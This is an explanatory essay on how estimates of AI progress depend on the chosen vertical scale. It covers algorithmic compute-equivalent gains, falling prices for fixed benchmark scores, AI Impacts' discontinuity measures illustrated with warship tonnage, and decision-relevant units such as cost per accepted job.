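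capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the return on more compute, and b rises as training methods improve. If b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, that factor is about six. The estimates range from no fall to a 50-fold fall, mostly because k is uncertain. The slope from Meta's LLaMA 2 models gives a fourfold fall, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives a twentyfold fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold.

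Using a fitted line also makes the estimate depend on the vertical scale. Doubling every capability score would double both k and Δb and leave their ratio unchanged. But the researchers measured k on LLaMA models and Δb on frontier models, which score higher. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. If a rescaling made those gains a fifth larger and left the LLaMA range unchanged, the extra 0.11 units would all be attributed to better methods, and the estimate would rise from sixfold to about elevenfold. Directly comparing two models with the same score avoids this dependence on the scale.

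The fit also assumes that methods improve at the same rate at every scale of compute. Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) give reason to doubt this. They compared newer methods with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers. At the level of loss that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ operations, all the tested improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 7.9. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might be equivalent to about 20 times more compute, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of better hardware. An earlier estimate for a decade of algorithmic progress was 22,000-fold.

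These figures can all be right if the gain grows with scale. Suppose the compute a new method needs to reach any score is the compute the old one needs, raised to the power 0.9. The gain is then 32-fold at a score for which the old method needs 10¹⁵ operations and 316-fold at one for which it needs 10²⁵. So a compute-equivalent gain means little without the score or the scale at which it was measured. At the largest scales, C_old is usually also an extrapolation, because nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²⁵ operations.

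### The price of a fixed score

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost about 0.04 cents a question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a 725-fold fall.

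The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new. It falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors match it. In 2025, Epoch AI found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score it held fixed.

None of these price series depends on the vertical scale, but an average across them may. Suppose the price falls 5-fold a year at a score of 50%, 10-fold at 70%, 20-fold at 90% and 80-fold at 98.8%. The geometric average is 10-fold for scores evenly spaced in accuracy (50%, 70% and 90%), but 20-fold for scores evenly spaced in log-odds (50%, 90% and 98.8%).

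Price indices that adjust for quality have a similar problem, because they use the distances between models' scores and not just their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) removed benchmarks suspected of contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data). This left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the price index.

Prices also reflect more than technology. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors are subsidising AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs. A fixed score is also not quite like a fixed good. A kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station produced it, but two models that both score 75% on GPQA may differ greatly on other tasks.

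### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of earlier progress, counted forward along an assumed trend, so the result depends on the vertical scale. A lag is also in years, but it does not depend on that scale because it is counted back to a system that existed.

Suppose the record ship size rises from 1,000 to 2,000 tons over a century, and the next year someone builds an 8,000-ton ship.

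| Assumed trend | Scale on which it is straight | Years of progress in the new ship | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tons | 600 | 599 years |
| Exponential | log(tons) | 200 | 199 years |
| Hyperbolic | −1/tons | 75 | 74 years |

All three trends pass through both earlier records. Choosing among them amounts to choosing the vertical scale on which past progress was steady.

Real ships show the same effect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) examined 38 technological trends. Under linear or exponential trends, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities of 10 to 100 years between 1637 and 1876, and their displacement had six. Under a hyperbolic trend, none of the seventeen remain. The *Great Eastern*, a huge civilian ship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the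 hyperbolic one.

A hyperbola that fits afterwards isn't necessarily one that a shipbuilder of the time should have expected, so the fit doesn't show that the jumps were imaginary. AI Impacts handled the choice of scale better for AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012. The researchers checked its error rate and the logarithm and inverse of that rate, and found less than ten years of discontinuity on each. The trend was poorly known because there were only two years of earlier contest results, but the conclusion was the same on all three scales.

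In the survey, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and ten events produced clear discontinuities of over a century. AI Impacts had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so discontinuities are probably less common in other trends.

Claims that a model is "five months ahead of trend" also depend on the vertical scale, because they extend a line past the last observed record. In hindsight, one can instead measure how long the nearest rival took to match the new system. This lag depends on how hard the rivals were trying, but not on the vertical scale.

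### Money, failures and odds

For many decisions, a natural unit is more useful than a lag. A unit suits a decision if each extra unit is worth about the same to the person deciding. For example, failures per thousand uses suits a company that pays the same amount to fix each failure. It doesn't suit a decision that depends on a limit, such as whether a model meets a contract that allows two failures per thousand uses. The useful measure for that decision is the date on which a model first meets the limit, which is the same on every scale.

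Odds of winning are a natural unit for strength in a contest, but the value of greater strength may follow a different scale. If the prize is $1,000, improving the odds from 1:1 to 2:1 adds $167 to the expected winnings, while improving them from 10:1 to 20:1 adds only $43. A competitor who wants prize money should plot the probability of winning, and one who wants to know how strong an opponent it could face should plot the odds.

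Money works well for a business, as long as the chart includes everything the business pays for. Another of Roodman and Bye's commenters argued that the cost of completed work will fall much more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because someone still has to check the results and repeat failed attempts. If a model charges a for each attempt, checking costs v, and attempts succeed independently with probability p, then

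average cost per accepted job = (a + v) / p

With a = $1, v = $5 and p = 50%, an accepted job costs $12. A 13-fold fall in the model's price, a, lowers that to $10.15, a saving of 15%. Raising the success rate, p, to 90% at the old price lowers it to $6.67. Zhu found that the price per token was falling but found no established fall in the price per completed task, because reasoning models use many more tokens.

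The $12 and the saving are both meaningful numbers, but they describe one kind of job at one firm. If checkers' wages rose, the curve would turn upward without any change in the models. Progress in a single technology can also look very different in two natural units. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy released per unit of weight, but it found no clear progress in explosive energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost was weak. A military planner limited by what a bomber can carry and one limited by budget would each have used a sensible unit but reached different conclusions about how much had changed.

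A hospital might track AI progress by counting misread scans, while a software company might track it by dollars spent per accepted code change. Combining their curves into one rate of AI progress requires deciding how much weight to give a misread scan relative to a dollar, and changing that weight can change the shape of the combined curve.
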